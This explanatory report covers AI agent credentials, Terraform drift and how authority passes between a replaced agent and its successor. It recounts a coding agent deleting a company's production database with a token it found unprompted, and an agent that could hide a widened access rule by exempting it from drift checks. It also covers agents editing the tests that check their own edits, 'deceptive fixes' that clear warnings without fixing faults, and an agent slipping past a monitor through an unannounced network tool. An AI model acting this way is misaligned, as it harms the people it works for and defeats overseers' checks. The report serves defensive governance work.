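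Another vendor, Token Security, found that 65% of the AI chatbots it studied had never been used, although their credentials were still active. It also found that 51% of the chatbots' actions on outside systems used credentials written directly into the configuration. Its chief executive, Itamar Apelblat, told Help Net Security that these connections to outside systems are easy to miss because users see only a helpful assistant (*AI agent intent is a starting point, not a security strategy*, 2026).

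In a 1Password survey of 1,000 security and engineering staff at large American companies, 40% of developers said they gave agents access that stayed live after a task ended. Help Net Security's *Your AI agents can reach data no one approved* (2026) also quoted a network administrator whose company's systems went down after a credential used by an agent expired. Nobody knew until then that the agent was using an expired credential, and finding the cause took a long time because the company had almost no audit trails for its non-human accounts. An outage like that gives a team a reason to prefer keys that never expire, but keeping a record of which keys its agents use is a better response.

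### The PocketOS deletion

In April 2026 a coding agent used a token left over from other work to delete the live database of PocketOS, which makes booking, payment and vehicle-tracking software for car-rental businesses. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page dates the deletion to 24 April. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, published an account the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

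The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine job in PocketOS's staging environment, where the company tests changes, when it hit a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosted PocketOS's systems. It needed a token to do this, so it searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to the job.

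Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also authorised every other operation in Railway's API, including deleting volumes. The agent sent a single request that deleted the production database in nine seconds. The backups stored with the volume appeared to be gone as well, and the most recent copy PocketOS could restore was three months old. The next day, a Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars from rental businesses that had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping those businesses rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails.

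The hosting company, Railway, later recovered all the data, according to its own account (Abdelwahab, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*). Railway keeps separate off-site backups in case of disaster. At the time, customers had 48 hours to undo a volume deletion made through Railway's website, but deletions made through its API took effect immediately. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to API deletions.

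Crane wrote that every Railway token is in effect all-powerful. Abdelwahab replied for Railway that the company offers narrower tokens and that PocketOS's token covered the whole account, but he conceded that the process for creating tokens did not make the choice obvious. The Daily WTF, a website about software failures, tried that process and found that even the narrowest token could do anything within one environment. So PocketOS could have had a token limited to staging, but not one limited to domains. If the domains belonged to the production system, any token that could manage them could also have deleted the production database. The Daily WTF also blamed PocketOS for leaving the token where an agent could find it and for relying on Railway alone for recent backups.

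The token came from Crane's earlier work, not from an agent PocketOS had replaced, so the case is only indirect evidence about succession. It is still relevant because the agent could use the token without having been given it. Changing the model the day before would have left the token in the same file, and closing any account the agent had would not have cancelled it. Crane wrote that the company would never have stored the token had it known what the token could do, so a list of credentials written from memory would have described it as a key for managing domains.

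## Infrastructure settings the earlier agent changed

Revoking an agent's account and keys does not undo the settings it changed. At the invented company, the remaining changes include the four that widened access. The agent made three of these in the infrastructure files and one in the cloud console. How long each change lasts, and whether anyone notices it, depends on how the company's tools compare the files with the running systems.

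### How infrastructure as code works

Yang, Guan and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Reconciliation with AI Agents*, put the market share of Terraform, a tool from the company HashiCorp, at 62%. A Terraform deployment has four steps:

1. An engineer or an agent declares the settings the company wants in text files.
2. The command `terraform plan` looks up the current settings of everything Terraform manages, compares them with the files and lists the changes that would make them match.
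3. The command `terraform apply` makes those changes. According to HashiCorp's *lifecycle reference*, it creates resources that are missing, updates those whose settings differ and destroys those that have disappeared from the files.
4. Terraform records what it manages in a state file, which it uses in the next comparison.

The configuration files hold the declared state, and the running systems are the actual state. Approved policy, meaning what accountable people decided to allow, may be in a document, a ticket or only in someone's memory. A plan compares the files with the systems but does not check either against approved policy.

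HashiCorp's *Detecting and Managing Drift with Terraform* defines configuration drift as a difference between the declared state and the actual state, but HashiCorp's *Run a refresh-only operation* measures drift against the state file instead. The two definitions can give different results after a refresh-only operation, which updates the state file to match the running systems and changes nothing else. There is then no drift by the second definition, even though the systems still differ from the declared state.

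Drift can start during deployment. *RIVA* (Abuzakuk, Crijns and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a cloud fault that creates a server without its intended network protection while Terraform reports success. Perhaps more often, someone deliberately bypasses the configuration files. Staff at a large cloud provider told Yang and colleagues that engineers do this to fix an outage quickly, try out performance settings or turn on extra logging while debugging. An operations agent with console access has the same reasons to bypass them.

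### One access rule and three ways to change it

This Terraform-style rule controls who can connect to the invented company's billing database:

```
resource "aws_vpc_security_group_ingress_rule" "billing_db" {
  security_group_id = aws_security_group.billing_db.id
  ip_protocol       = "tcp"
  from_port         = 5432
  to_port           = 5432
  cidr_ipv4         = "10.0.8.0/24"
}
```

The last setting allows connections from 256 addresses inside the company, and company policy allows only those. The agent, perhaps while trying to get an outside reporting service to connect, replaces it with a range that covers the whole internet:

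```
-  cidr_ipv4         = "10.0.8.0/24"
+  cidr_ipv4         = "0.0.0.0/0"
```

#### The agent changes the running system

If the agent makes this change in the cloud console, the files still contain the narrow range. A refresh-only plan, in shortened form, would report:

```
Note: Objects have changed outside of Terraform
  ~ cidr_ipv4 = "10.0.8.0/24" -> "0.0.0.0/0"
```

An ordinary plan shows the arrow the other way round, because it lists what Terraform would do to restore the declared setting:

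```
  ~ cidr_ipv4 = "0.0.0.0/0" -> "10.0.8.0/24"
Plan: 0 to add, 1 to change, 0 to destroy.
```

The next deployment would therefore close the database again, even if nobody had noticed that it was open.

Real reports can be harder to read. HashiCorp's *Manage resource drift* has the reader swap a server's network rules for a new set that opens port 8080 to the internet. The plan shows this as one long identifier replacing another, so an operator has to look up which port the new rules open.

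Terraform also misses some direct changes. It checks the resources it already manages, and Yang and colleagues note that it cannot discover new ones. If the agent had left the billing rule alone and added a second, wider rule, the plan would not have shown it. The invented company's console change may well be a rule of this kind, which would explain why later deployments have not removed it.

#### Someone merges the agent's edit

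Suppose instead that the agent edits the file and a colleague merges the edit. The plan shows the wider range once, just before the deployment. After that, the files and the system agree, and every later plan reports:

```
No changes. Your infrastructure matches the configuration.
```

The message is accurate, but the database is open to the internet, which violates company policy. There is no drift because both states changed together.

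#### The agent changes the check

The agent can also change what the comparison covers. Terraform lets the author of a file exempt chosen settings:

```
  lifecycle {
    ignore_changes = [cidr_ipv4]
  }
```

HashiCorp offers this option for settings that another program properly manages, such as labels on a server. Terraform uses the declared value when it creates the resource but never proposes to correct later changes to the setting. With the exemption in place, the agent could widen the billing rule in the console and an ordinary plan would show no changes. A refresh-only plan would show the change, but only until someone accepted it into the state file.

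Security scanners have exemptions too. *CodeCureAgent* (2025) describes an agent that handles scanner warnings in ordinary software. When it classifies a warning as false, it can add a comment that suppresses all warnings on that line. This is sensible if the classification is right, but the comment would also hide a real fault that someone later introduced on the same line.

Many companies also run automatic tests on each proposed edit, and the files that define those tests are usually in the same repository as the rest of the code. An edit can therefore change the test that checks it, in which case a pass is not independent evidence that the edit is safe. Soualhi and Suleiman (2026) call this "circular verification" in *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure*. Agents occasionally make such edits. About 4.5% of the merged agent contributions in the paper's data changed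 application code and infrastructure together, and more than 70% of those changed the files that control testing and deployment. *Specifying and Maintaining Agentic Workflows* (2026) summarises work by Ghaleb, who also found that agents seldom edit such files.

An agent can get past a security check without changing the check or fixing the fault it found. In *TerraProbe*, Alsaid, Nebolisa and Abbas (2026) gave three models Terraform files with a security warning and asked for a minimal repair. With Google's small gemini-2.5-flash-lite, 83.3% of the repairs cleared the warning, but only 10.4% left a file with no warnings. Complete before-and-after plans could be compared for 14 of that model's repairs to real-world files, and 10 of the 14 had cleared the warning but left the fault in place. The paper uses the term "deceptive fixes" for these, which describes the outcome and not the model's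 intention. In nine cases, a permission covering every resource remained. The sample is small, the models are old, and each had one attempt with a prompt that did not explain what the check was for.

| How the agent opened the database | Declared state | Actual state | Approved policy | Ordinary plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed the rule in the console | Internal only | Open | Internal only | Proposes to narrow the rule |
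| Edited the file, and someone merged and deployed it | Open | Open | Internal only | No changes |
| Added an exemption, then changed the rule in the console | Internal only | Open | Internal only | No changes |

### Why a merged edit lasts longest

A merged edit survives because Terraform, which removes other unauthorised changes, maintains it. Suppose a security engineer at the invented company notices the open database and narrows the rule in the console. Terraform treats the correction as drift, and the next deployment opens the database again. If the company rebuilds its systems from the files after an outage, or uses them to set up a second region, the new systems will also have the wide rule. An exempted console change would not survive a rebuild, because the rebuilt rule would start from the narrow range in the file.

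A successor has little reason to question the edit. The rule is in the official files, the running system matches it, and the project's history shows that somebody accepted it. No study has tested how successors treat access rules they inherit, but Yang and colleagues saw a related tendency. They asked an agent to update the files after somebody had changed the running system. The agent sometimes concluded that it should reapply the old files instead, which would have undone the change. They blame Terraform's long plan reports, which present the files as correct. An agent's memory and written procedures can similarly preserve an old decision.

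The project's history may not show which changes the predecessor made. In *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?*, Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe (2026) examined 349,156 pull requests (proposed edits that can be reviewed before merging) that changed infrastructure files on GitHub between January 2025 and May 2026. Of those involving an AI agent, 72% did not come from an openly labelled agent. Most came from a developer's account, and the agent's part was visible only in the details of individual commits. A company that searched its history for the old agent's account name could miss much of the agent's work.

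### How often agents widen access

Agent-written infrastructure changes have quickly become common. Barrak and colleagues counted fewer than 100 a month before May 2025 and 8,057 in May 2026, about 23% of that month's total. These are minimum figures because an agent may leave no trace.

They also estimated that 14.2% of pull requests from agents working through other accounts broadened permissions, compared with 9.5% from openly labelled agents and 9.8% from people. AI models classified the pull requests and a human audit corrected for their errors, but the remaining uncertainty is large enough that the groups may not differ. The invented agent's 3 in 30 would be ordinary for an agent or a person. When agents added resources to an existing set of files, 24.1% of the pull requests broadened permissions. Much of this must be legitimate, because a new service usually needs access to something.

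What the prompt asks for heavily affects whether agents write less secure files than people do. Shaw (2026), in *Compared to What?*, ran three security scanners on 1,196 files from 12 model configurations and 634 files written by people. Among files of similar size, the models' files had 3.21 to 3.87 times as many warnings per resource as the human-written ones. The ratio was highest, at 4.9, for files with a single resource and fell to 1.4 for files with twenty or more, where the difference could be due to chance.

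Of the 100 tasks in Shaw's comparison, 52 asked for something insecure, such as a server with an open login port, so part of the gap comes from models doing what they were asked. When Shaw excluded those tasks, every configuration still produced more warnings than the human files, by a factor of 2.4 to 3.9. Only 15 tasks specified neither secure nor insecure settings, too few to show what models do by default. The human files came from three public repositories, which may be tidier than a typical company's.

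Asking a model for secure code in general terms does not reliably produce it. *Can Developers rely on LLMs for Secure IaC Development?* (2026) found that when the prompt asked for secure code, 44% of ChatGPT's outputs and 34% of Gemini's still contained security faults, without any warning. Detailed rules can work much better. In *Evaluating and Preventing Security Smells in AI-Generated Ansible Code*, Konala, Kumar and colleagues (2026) had 16 models write setup files for two common server programs. Without security guidance, all 16 did worse than human developers. With a published security standard in the prompt, the best model met 95–100% of it, compared with 23–43% for the human files, but 12 of the 16 models still failed because they could not follow so many instructions at once.

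An earlier agent with good written guidance may have left better files than its human colleagues would have. If the company loses that guidance when it changes models, the replacement agent could start adding weaker rules to the same files.

### How closely people review the changes

A person normally reviews an edit to the files before anyone deploys it, which should make merged edits safer than console changes. However, the evidence suggests that this review is often light.

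Soualhi and Suleiman studied merged pull requests from June and July 2025 in GitHub projects with more than 100 stars, focusing on agent pull requests that changed application code and infrastructure together. In one dataset, 43.1% of these had no comment or review from anyone except the author, and in the other, 56.2% had none. The figure for human pull requests of the same type was 19%. Half of the unreviewed agent pull requests merged in about 31 minutes or less.

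The 56.2% and 19% figures rest on only 80 agent and 79 human contributions. A larger comparison looked at 2,232 contributions of all types by outsiders with no right to change the project themselves. Reviewers examined 82.7% of the human ones and 63.6% of the agents'. After adjustment for size and other factors, the odds of review were 63.7% lower for agents. (Odds exaggerate the difference to the ear, since the unadjusted gap is 19 percentage points.)

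Even when a change had "no outside review", the developer who ran the agent may have read every line before submitting it, or discussed it with a colleague in a chat that left no public record. But that developer also wanted the task finished, and is a poor substitute for someone whose job is to check whether the billing database should accept connections from the internet. The data are also more than a year old and come from open-source projects. A company with a dedicated operations team may do better.

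Somewhat more reassuringly, Barrak and colleagues found that maintainers merged agents' pull requests less often than people's within the same project. The gap was 4 percentage points for agents working through other accounts and 10.4 for labelled agents. However, maintainers did not seem more suspicious of agents when an edit broadened permissions. For those edits, the gap between people and agents working through other accounts was 1.6 points and may be zero.

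Maintainers explicitly rejected an estimated 3% to 6% of the agent pull requests that projects closed without merging, and more than half of those closed had no stated reason. A successor that searched the history for access its predecessor requested but did not receive would find very little explanation.

### Agents that look for drift

The new agent may have to find drift itself, using diagnostic tools that can give wrong results. A command that should fetch a server's logs might return nothing because the server has logged nothing or because the command is broken.

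Abuzakuk and colleagues built RIVA to deal with this problem. One AI agent takes a property from the infrastructure specification and decides whether the live system has it. A second agent writes and runs the diagnostic commands. The agents share a history of commands and results, and the first agent may not reach a conclusion until that history contains K different commands for the property. With K set to 2, a check that a server is reachable might need both a ping and a test message.

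RIVA was tested on AIOpsLab, a Microsoft benchmark in which agents detect, locate and diagnose faults in cloud services. The test compared RIVA with a single agent that alternates between reasoning and running tools. Both used the open model gpt-oss-120b. In some runs, the log tool or the metrics tool silently returned an empty answer. The table gives the share of tasks completed correctly.

| Condition | Single agent | RIVA, K = 1 | RIVA, K = 2 | RIVA, K = 3 |
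|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tools working | 28.0% | 27.7% | 43.8% | 0% |
| Log tool returns nothing | 25.9% | 24.8% | 46.7% | 0% |
| Metrics tool returns nothing | 28.6% | 29.0% | 53.3% | 0% |

Requiring a second command raised the average score across the two faulty tools from 27.3% for the single agent to 50.0% for RIVA with K = 2. Requiring a third made the agents fail, because the benchmark did not offer three ways to check the same thing and they looped until they ran out of steps.

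RIVA also did better with a broken tool than with working ones, so small differences in the table probably mean little. The benchmark tasks concern faults in running services more than mismatches with Terraform files, and Abuzakuk and colleagues call the benchmark too restrictive. Even at its best setting, RIVA failed about half the time. A perfect version would still accept the invented company's merged edits, because it treats the specification as correct.

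### Agents that write drift into the files

When someone has changed the running systems directly, Yang and colleagues' system, NSync, edits the Terraform files to match. An ordinary Terraform deployment works in the opposite direction, changing the systems to match the files.

NSync starts from the cloud provider's log, which records every change whether it came from Terraform, the console or a script, so it can find new resources that Terraform would miss. It discards requests that only read information, and a language model labels the rest as creating, deleting, updating, attaching or detaching something. NSync then removes steps that cancel out, such as attaching a disk and detaching it again. An agent edits the Terraform files, receives a report of any remaining drift, reviews its edits and tries again. It cannot test its work on the live systems, because a mistake there could cause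 an outage. After a successful run, it saves notes for the next one.

The test used 372 drift scenarios in five public Terraform projects, each with 47 to 1,930 resources. NSync and the comparison agent both ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the comparison agent had only general tools for editing files and running commands.

| Measure | NSync | Comparison agent |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on a single attempt | 80% | 49% |
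| At least one of three attempts correct | 97% | 71% |
| Average tokens (units of text processed) per task | 0.47 million | 0.69 million |

The single-attempt figure matters more in practice, because an operator given three different edits still has to work out which is right. A system of this design would probably score higher today, since current models are well ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

An edit counted as correct if the files ended up matching the running systems. Most scenarios came from Amazon's operating guides, and none tested whether NSync could recognise a change that nobody should have made. Yang and colleagues state that NSync currently works on the assumption that it should absorb every change it detects, and they leave deciding which changes to reverse for future work. They also list account information among the noise in the logs. That is reasonable for matching files to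 systems, but someone deciding whether to keep a change would first want to know which account made it.

### Keeping a change or reversing it

Absorbing a change into the configuration files is often right. If an engineer raises a server's memory during an outage and the service still needs it, the next deployment will remove the extra memory unless someone updates the files. HashiCorp's tutorial ends by absorbing the change for this reason. The reader adds the new network rules to the files, links them to the existing resources and deploys, after which the server has both its old and new access.

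The same procedure would do harm at the invented company. Its console change is outside the files and may be outside anything Terraform manages. If the company ran a tool like NSync just before replacing the agent, the tool could find the extra rule in the cloud logs and write it into the files. The successor would then inherit four access-widening changes in the declared state instead of three. Terraform would reapply the fourth at every deployment, and the files and systems would no longer differ. Nobody would have approved the rule unless the person who merged the routine clean-up edit had checked what it allowed.

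The alternative, automatically reversing all drift, would remove the extra rule, but also emergency repairs that services still depend on. Under either policy, the goal is to make the files and systems match, but the choice depends on whether the company wants the access.

If the person responsible for the billing database would approve the rule if someone proposed it today, it belongs in the files, along with that person's name and the reason. Otherwise, the company should remove it from both the files and the running system. When nobody can say what a rule is for, the company can check the database's connection logs before removing it, in case the reporting service still uses it.

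## When a replacement may use its predecessor's authority

Even if the invented company cancelled every stray key and corrected every infrastructure file, it would still have to decide whether its new agent may use the remaining permissions. The new agent can probably log in, but this shows only that the account is still open. Someone granted those permissions to a particular agent, perhaps because of how that agent behaved. Whether the grant also covers the replacement depends partly on whether the two agents count as the same account holder, and current systems differ on this.

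### Who holds the account

#### An employee's login

The crudest arrangement is to let an agent use an employee's own password or token. Outside systems then identify the agent only as the employee, so changing its model doesn't change its access. A new agent with the same login has the same access too, and deleting the old agent leaves the employee's account open.

Microsoft and Google both support a more careful version, in which the agent has its own identity but acts for a signed-in user. Microsoft issues a token that carries both identities, and the agent can reach only what the user can access and has consented to let it use. Google Cloud records both identities in its logs. An investigator can therefore tell a replacement with a new identity from its predecessor, although the replacement's access still depends on the user's.

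#### A shared service account

A service account belongs to software instead of a person, and several programs can use the same one. Microsoft says that in Foundry, its service for building and running agents, agents still in development within one project similarly share a single identity, so that administrators set up permissions once and developers can try out new agents without asking for permissions again. The identity lasts until someone deletes the project. A new agent in the project therefore starts with the permissions granted for its predecessors, and deleting an old agent removes none of them.

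When a team publishes an agent that uses a shared identity, Foundry creates a separate identity for it. The shared identity's roles do not carry over, so the team has to assign them again. Microsoft now gives every new agent its own identity from the start, but older agents keep the shared one until someone recreates them.

#### Google's identity for each deployed agent

Google Cloud builds an agent's identity from the address of the resource that hosts it. If a company deletes an agent and deploys another with the same name, code and configuration, the replacement gets a new address and so a new identity. Google Cloud states that the old grants do not apply to it, so administrators have to grant the roles again. The old grants stay in the company's access policies as inactive entries until someone removes them by hand.

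Whether a new model inherits its predecessor's access can depend on how the team installs it. In the sample code in Google Cloud's *Use Agent Identity with Agent Runtime*, the model's name is one line of the agent's program, and a team can update the program on an existing deployment. The identity belongs to the deployment, so an agent updated this way should keep its identity and all its grants. If the team instead deletes the agent and redeploys it with the new model, the new deployment starts without them.

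A newly deployed agent can already have permissions when it starts. Google Cloud lets administrators grant a role to every agent in a project, including agents that do not exist yet. It suggests doing this for common needs such as logging, and granting access to data one agent at a time. If a team granted a data permission to the whole project to save effort, every later agent in the project would receive it.

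On Cloud Run, another Google service that can host agents, an agent's identity ends in the service's name instead of a generated number, according to Google Cloud's *Authenticate your AI agents*. A replacement deployed under the old name would apparently have the same identity as its predecessor. The guide doesn't specify whether the predecessor's grants would then work again, so a company that doesn't want the replacement to inherit them should test this or choose a new name.

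#### Microsoft's shared template

Entra, Microsoft's directory of accounts, creates each agent's identity from a template called a blueprint, which represents a type of agent, such as a sales agent. Administrators can grant permissions to one agent's identity or to the blueprint's representative in their organisation. Microsoft says a permission granted at the blueprint level reaches "all present and future agent identities" created from that blueprint, if the developer has marked the outside service it covers as inheritable and an administrator has consented to the permission.

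If the old agent at the invented company had inherited 10 of its 40 permissions from a blueprint and been granted the other 30 directly, a new agent from the same blueprint would start with only those 10. An administrator would not see them on the new identity's own page, because inherited permissions appear only in the tokens the agent receives while running. The security firm Compass Security tested the system and found that listing an identity's permissions did not reveal them either. The administrator also has to examine the blueprint to work out what a new agent can do.

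The inherited set can also grow. Microsoft's *Configure inheritable permissions for agent identity blueprints* describes an "all allowed" setting, under which agents automatically inherit any permission that administrators later grant to their blueprint for that service. Microsoft advises organisations to check which inherited permissions their agents use and to remove the rest. It also gives the example of a developer who excludes the permissions of a privileged-operations agent from inheritance, so that each installation needs a new decision. That approach would suit the invented company's agent.

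Microsoft lets administrators assign roles on Azure, its cloud service, to an agent's identity but not to a blueprint. A replacement agent therefore doesn't inherit its predecessor's access to a storage account or database if that access came from such a role.

If only the model changes, the identity stays the same. Microsoft treats any edit to a Foundry agent, even a change to one prompt, as a new version of that agent, which keeps its identity and access.

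Deleting one agent's identity leaves the blueprint and its permissions in place for the next agent. Deleting the blueprint deletes all the identities created from it, though Microsoft says this can start hours or days later. Administrators can restore the deleted objects within 30 days. They can also disable the blueprint, which Microsoft says prevents all of its agents from logging in.

| Account design | Only the model changes | Company deploys a new agent | Company deletes the old agent |
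|---|---|---|---|
| Employee's login | Same access | Same access, if it uses the same login | Employee's account stays open |
| Shared service account | Same access | Same access | Account keeps its permissions |
| Google agent identity | Same access, if the team updates the existing deployment | New identity, with only default and project-wide permissions | Old grants stay listed but inactive |
| Microsoft Entra agent identity | Same access | New identity, with the blueprint's inheritable permissions | Old identity goes, blueprint's permissions stay |

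The Google and Microsoft designs separate one deployed agent from the next, which is an improvement over a shared account. But in the most common kind of replacement, an organisation puts a different model behind an existing identity, and all four designs allow the new model to keep every permission.

### Authorization continuity

Zhang and Zhang's proposal from July 2026 deals with this case. They ask when a grant of authority survives a change to the agent that holds it, and call the problem authorization continuity. In their scheme, a person who grants authority fixes three things at the start:

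- The effect ceiling, B, is the full set of effects the agent may ever have under this grant. An effect is a type of operation on a particular resource, such as changing records in the billing database.
- The initial active authority, P(0), is the part of the ceiling that the agent may use from the first day.
- The transition envelope is the list of changes that the grant may survive, such as an edited instruction or a new tool.

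A program outside the agent's control, called the monitor, checks each protected action. As the work changes, the agent's software can propose a different set of permissions. The monitor keeps only the part that lies inside the ceiling:

P(t) = P_proposed(t) ∩ B

For the invented company, the ceiling might allow an agent to read billing records, change billing records and restart servers. The agent starts with permission only to read the records and restart servers. When an update damages some records, the agent's software proposes adding the rights to change them and to delete tables. The monitor can grant the right to change records if it has the evidence the company requires, perhaps an open repair ticket. It refuses the right to delete tables whatever the evidence, because deleting tables is outside the ceiling. Only a person can raise the ceiling, by issuing a new grant. The agent can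 give up permissions at any time without evidence.

#### Why effects stay inside the ceiling

In the proof, Req(a) is the set of effects the monitor predicts for action a, Eff(a) is the set of the action's actual effects, and ⊆ means "lies entirely within".

1. The monitor's estimate covers everything the action really does, so Eff(a) ⊆ Req(a). This is an assumption about the monitor.
2. The monitor admits an action only if the estimated effects lie within the active authority, so Req(a) ⊆ P(t).
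3. The active authority is what remains after the monitor removes everything outside the ceiling, so P(t) ⊆ B.

Together these give Eff(a) ⊆ Req(a) ⊆ P(t) ⊆ B. If every protected action goes through the monitor and the agent cannot alter the monitor, no sequence of changes to the agent can take its effects outside the ceiling. The same holds for helpers, as long as each receives no more authority than the agent that created it.

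The first step is the hardest to secure in practice, and Zhang and Zhang give an example of how it can fail. In it, an agent is allowed to run tests but not to use the network. Its software loads a new network tool without notifying the monitor, and the agent then runs a test that sends its output through that tool. The monitor allows the run because tests are permitted, and the data leaves the company. The agent can repeat this any number of times.

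#### Evidence of good performance

Many organisations plan to give agents more authority as they prove themselves. Zhang and Zhang accept this up to a ceiling on the agent's permissions, but object to letting good performance raise the ceiling. An agent often produces the evidence in its own favour, such as passed tests and completed tasks. If it can produce enough to unlock everything under the ceiling, security is guaranteed only at the ceiling, even if fewer permissions are active today. A tighter guarantee needs some evidence that the agent cannot produce, such as a person's signature or an outside evaluation.

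They also observe that an agent's active authority tends to rise and stay high, because evidence accumulates and nothing forces the agent to give permissions up. This is privilege creep, though a ceiling limits it. They propose dropping any permission the agent has not used for a set number of steps. That reduces everyday exposure, but a compromised agent could regain a dropped permission the same way it first earned it.

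#### Why a change of provider can end a grant

The envelope and the ceiling are separate tests. A proposal that exceeds the ceiling loses only the excess, while a change outside the envelope suspends the whole grant before the next protected action, even if no permission has changed.

The invented company might test its agent for a month and then approve it, with an envelope that covers new versions of the model from the same provider. If the company later moves to another provider, the grant stops because the envelope doesn't cover that change, even if the account, the ceiling and all 40 permissions stay the same. Somebody then has to decide whether to issue a new grant. The company approved the permissions for an agent it had tested, and those tests provide little evidence of how the new provider's model will behave. This is consistent with Kang and colleagues' finding that models with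 the same files differ slightly in how well they follow rules.

If the grant stops during a changeover, an operations agent has no authority to restart a failed server. A company could write a wider envelope that allows a change of provider, but it would then be accepting in advance a model that it has never seen. With an envelope, someone at least has to make that choice when granting the authority, which none of the four account designs requires.

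An envelope works only if the monitor detects each change. A provider may change a model without changing its name, which Zhang and Zhang list as an unsolved problem. Two individually permitted changes can also be unsafe together, as when a new software package and a later settings edit open a path to the network. Their paper contains no measurements, so it is unknown how often an envelope would stop a harmless replacement.

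### Authorization succession

Zhang and Zhang's model covers a single agent as it changes, but not what should happen when that agent has several successors. Zhu and Wang (2026) address that problem in *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*, which is about agents that rewrite and copy themselves. A company creates the same problem when it splits an agent's job in two or runs the old and new agents side by side for a week.

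#### Two successors and one budget

In one example, an agent that may spend 100 units on payments produces two successors, each with a harmless change to its code. Under a rule that checks each successor separately, both receive the original grant because neither exceeds the original ceiling on its own. Together they can spend 200 units, although nobody approved more than 100. If each of them split again, the four resulting agents could spend 400.

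Zhu and Wang prevent this with a ledger outside the agents' control. It applies one rule to all the successors together:

amount already spent + sum of the active agents' remaining budgets ≤ original grant

If the first agent has used 25 of its 100 units, its successors share the remaining 75. Two successors could receive 40 and 35, for example, but not 75 each.

Most permissions, such as the right to change billing records, cannot be divided between successors the way a budget can. The working version of the ledger therefore lets only one active agent hold each such permission at a time. This also reduces the risk of agents combining their permissions. If one successor may read sensitive data and the other may send messages outside the company, the two could cooperate to send the data out, which the original grant might not have allowed. Zhu and Wang require a single valid authorisation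 for the complete operation, so the two agents cannot carry it out by combining separate permissions.

#### Replacement in one indivisible step

A company that replaces an agent by hand usually activates the new agent and shuts off the old one in separate steps. If it activates the new agent first and the process fails before the second step, both agents have authority. If it shuts off the old agent first, the same failure leaves neither with authority, and the servers go unattended.

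In Zhu and Wang's scheme, the new agent has no authority while someone independent of it checks it. The ledger then reserves the authority the new agent will receive, and the old agent cannot start new protected actions in the meantime. Finally, the ledger closes the old agent and activates the new one in a single database transaction, which either happens completely or not at all. Every protected action happens before or after this transaction, so the two agents never hold the same authority at once.

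The independent check has to come from a party that the new agent's proposer does not control. An agent cannot approve its own successor or create helper accounts to supply the approvals.

#### Cutting off descendants

The ledger records all of each agent's ancestors. If an administrator revokes an agent, the ledger refuses every later request from its descendants, so nobody has to find them first. A descendant that has been offline for six months will have its first request refused when it returns.

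This would help at the invented company, where the old agent created two helper accounts, but only if the company had registered both helpers as descendants and their requests passed through the ledger. Keys that an agent made for itself without telling anyone meet neither condition.

In an ordinary replacement, the successor gets its authority from its predecessor, which makes it the predecessor's descendant. Closing the predecessor as part of the handover leaves the successor working, but revoking the predecessor would cut off the successor too. A board that dismisses an agent for misconduct and wants to disown everything that came from it therefore needs what Zhu and Wang call an independent re-root. Every agent under the old grant stops, and then an outside authority issues a new grant with no connection to the old one, which leaves a gap in service.

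#### Going back to an earlier version

When a new agent performs badly, a company may reinstall the old one. If the restored files are identical to the originals, a system that recognises agents by their files might give the old agent back any broad authority it held before.

Zhu and Wang treat the restored version as a new agent. It gets a new number, needs a new approval and receives at most what the agent it replaces has left. If the line of agents has used 90 of its 100 units, the restored version can receive at most 10. Revocations stay in force, so the company can recover working software quickly without recovering permissions that someone has since withdrawn.

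#### What the tests covered

Zhu and Wang proved these properties on the assumption that all protected actions go through the ledger and that its records are complete and genuine. They then built a prototype and wrote 32 test cases, 14 that it should allow and 18 that it should refuse. Most changed one part of an agent, such as its code, model route or memory policy. The rest covered succession, including a split budget, a reused old approval and an agent that certified itself. They ran each case twice, using a different way of sending commands each time, and the prototype gave the right result in all 64 runs.

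They compared the ledger with simplified versions of four other rules:

| Rule | Correct results out of 32 |
|---|---|
| Keep the grant for as long as the session lasts | 14 |
| Refuse any successor that differs from its predecessor | 18 |
| Revoke access along chains of delegation | 23 |
| Check each successor separately against a fixed ceiling | 29 |
| Shared ledger | 32 |

Keeping the grant for the session allowed all 18 violations, while refusing every changed successor blocked all 14 legitimate cases. Separate checks handled 29 of the 32 cases correctly, but the scores depend on which cases Zhu and Wang chose to write, so this result does not mean that separate checks would handle about 90% of real replacements.

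Another test killed the program at 16 points while it was saving a handover. Each time it recovered with exactly one agent in charge, the old one in 12 cases and the new one in 4. A further test tried 32 orders of commands from two competing successors, and exactly one successor won each time. The commands ran one after another on a single system, so this test does not show how the ledger would handle simultaneous requests across many machines.

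Finally, they connected the prototype to two public projects for agents that change their own code, OurArk and the Darwin Gödel Machine. In each, the ledger activated one successor and rejected a later request from its predecessor. The researchers scripted the change to the Darwin Gödel Machine agent and did not run that system's full self-improvement process. The prototype also does not verify who sends it commands. The tests are good evidence that the design works as specified, but no company has reported using it to replace a working agent.

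### Checking authority at the moment of action

Both proposals depend on a check when an action takes effect. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) examines what goes wrong when systems check earlier. An agent reads an approval, prepares a software release and is about to publish it when the owner withdraws the approval. The release has not changed, so a service that checks only whether it is the right version publishes it anyway.

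One plausible hazard in a handover is that a successor picks up work its predecessor prepared under approvals that have since lapsed. Santos-Grueiro found related faults in deployed software but did not study handovers. Of 17 security advisories for three agent products, 12 described approvals that did not cover what the agent then did, and 5 described approvals that stayed valid after a change that should have voided them, such as a rewritten script.

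Santos-Grueiro's remedy, commit-time authorization, requires one complete and current justification at the moment the change becomes permanent. The parts of that justification must belong together. For example, suppose one approval covers version 7 of a support ticket. The ticket moves to version 8, and an owner approves a change to that version but then withdraws the approval. A careless check might combine the first approval, which is still live, with the correct version number from the second. Both facts are current, but the service should refuse the change because no live approval covers a change to version 8.

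Agents do not reliably make this check themselves. In 18 tasks, Santos-Grueiro told five models the authorisation rule and then changed a fact their approval depended on. Without notice that the fact had changed, all five usually finished the task with an unauthorised change, even when they had a tool that could have revealed the problem. Timely notice prevented nearly all unauthorised changes by GPT, Fable and Sonnet, but fewer by Qwen and Gemma.

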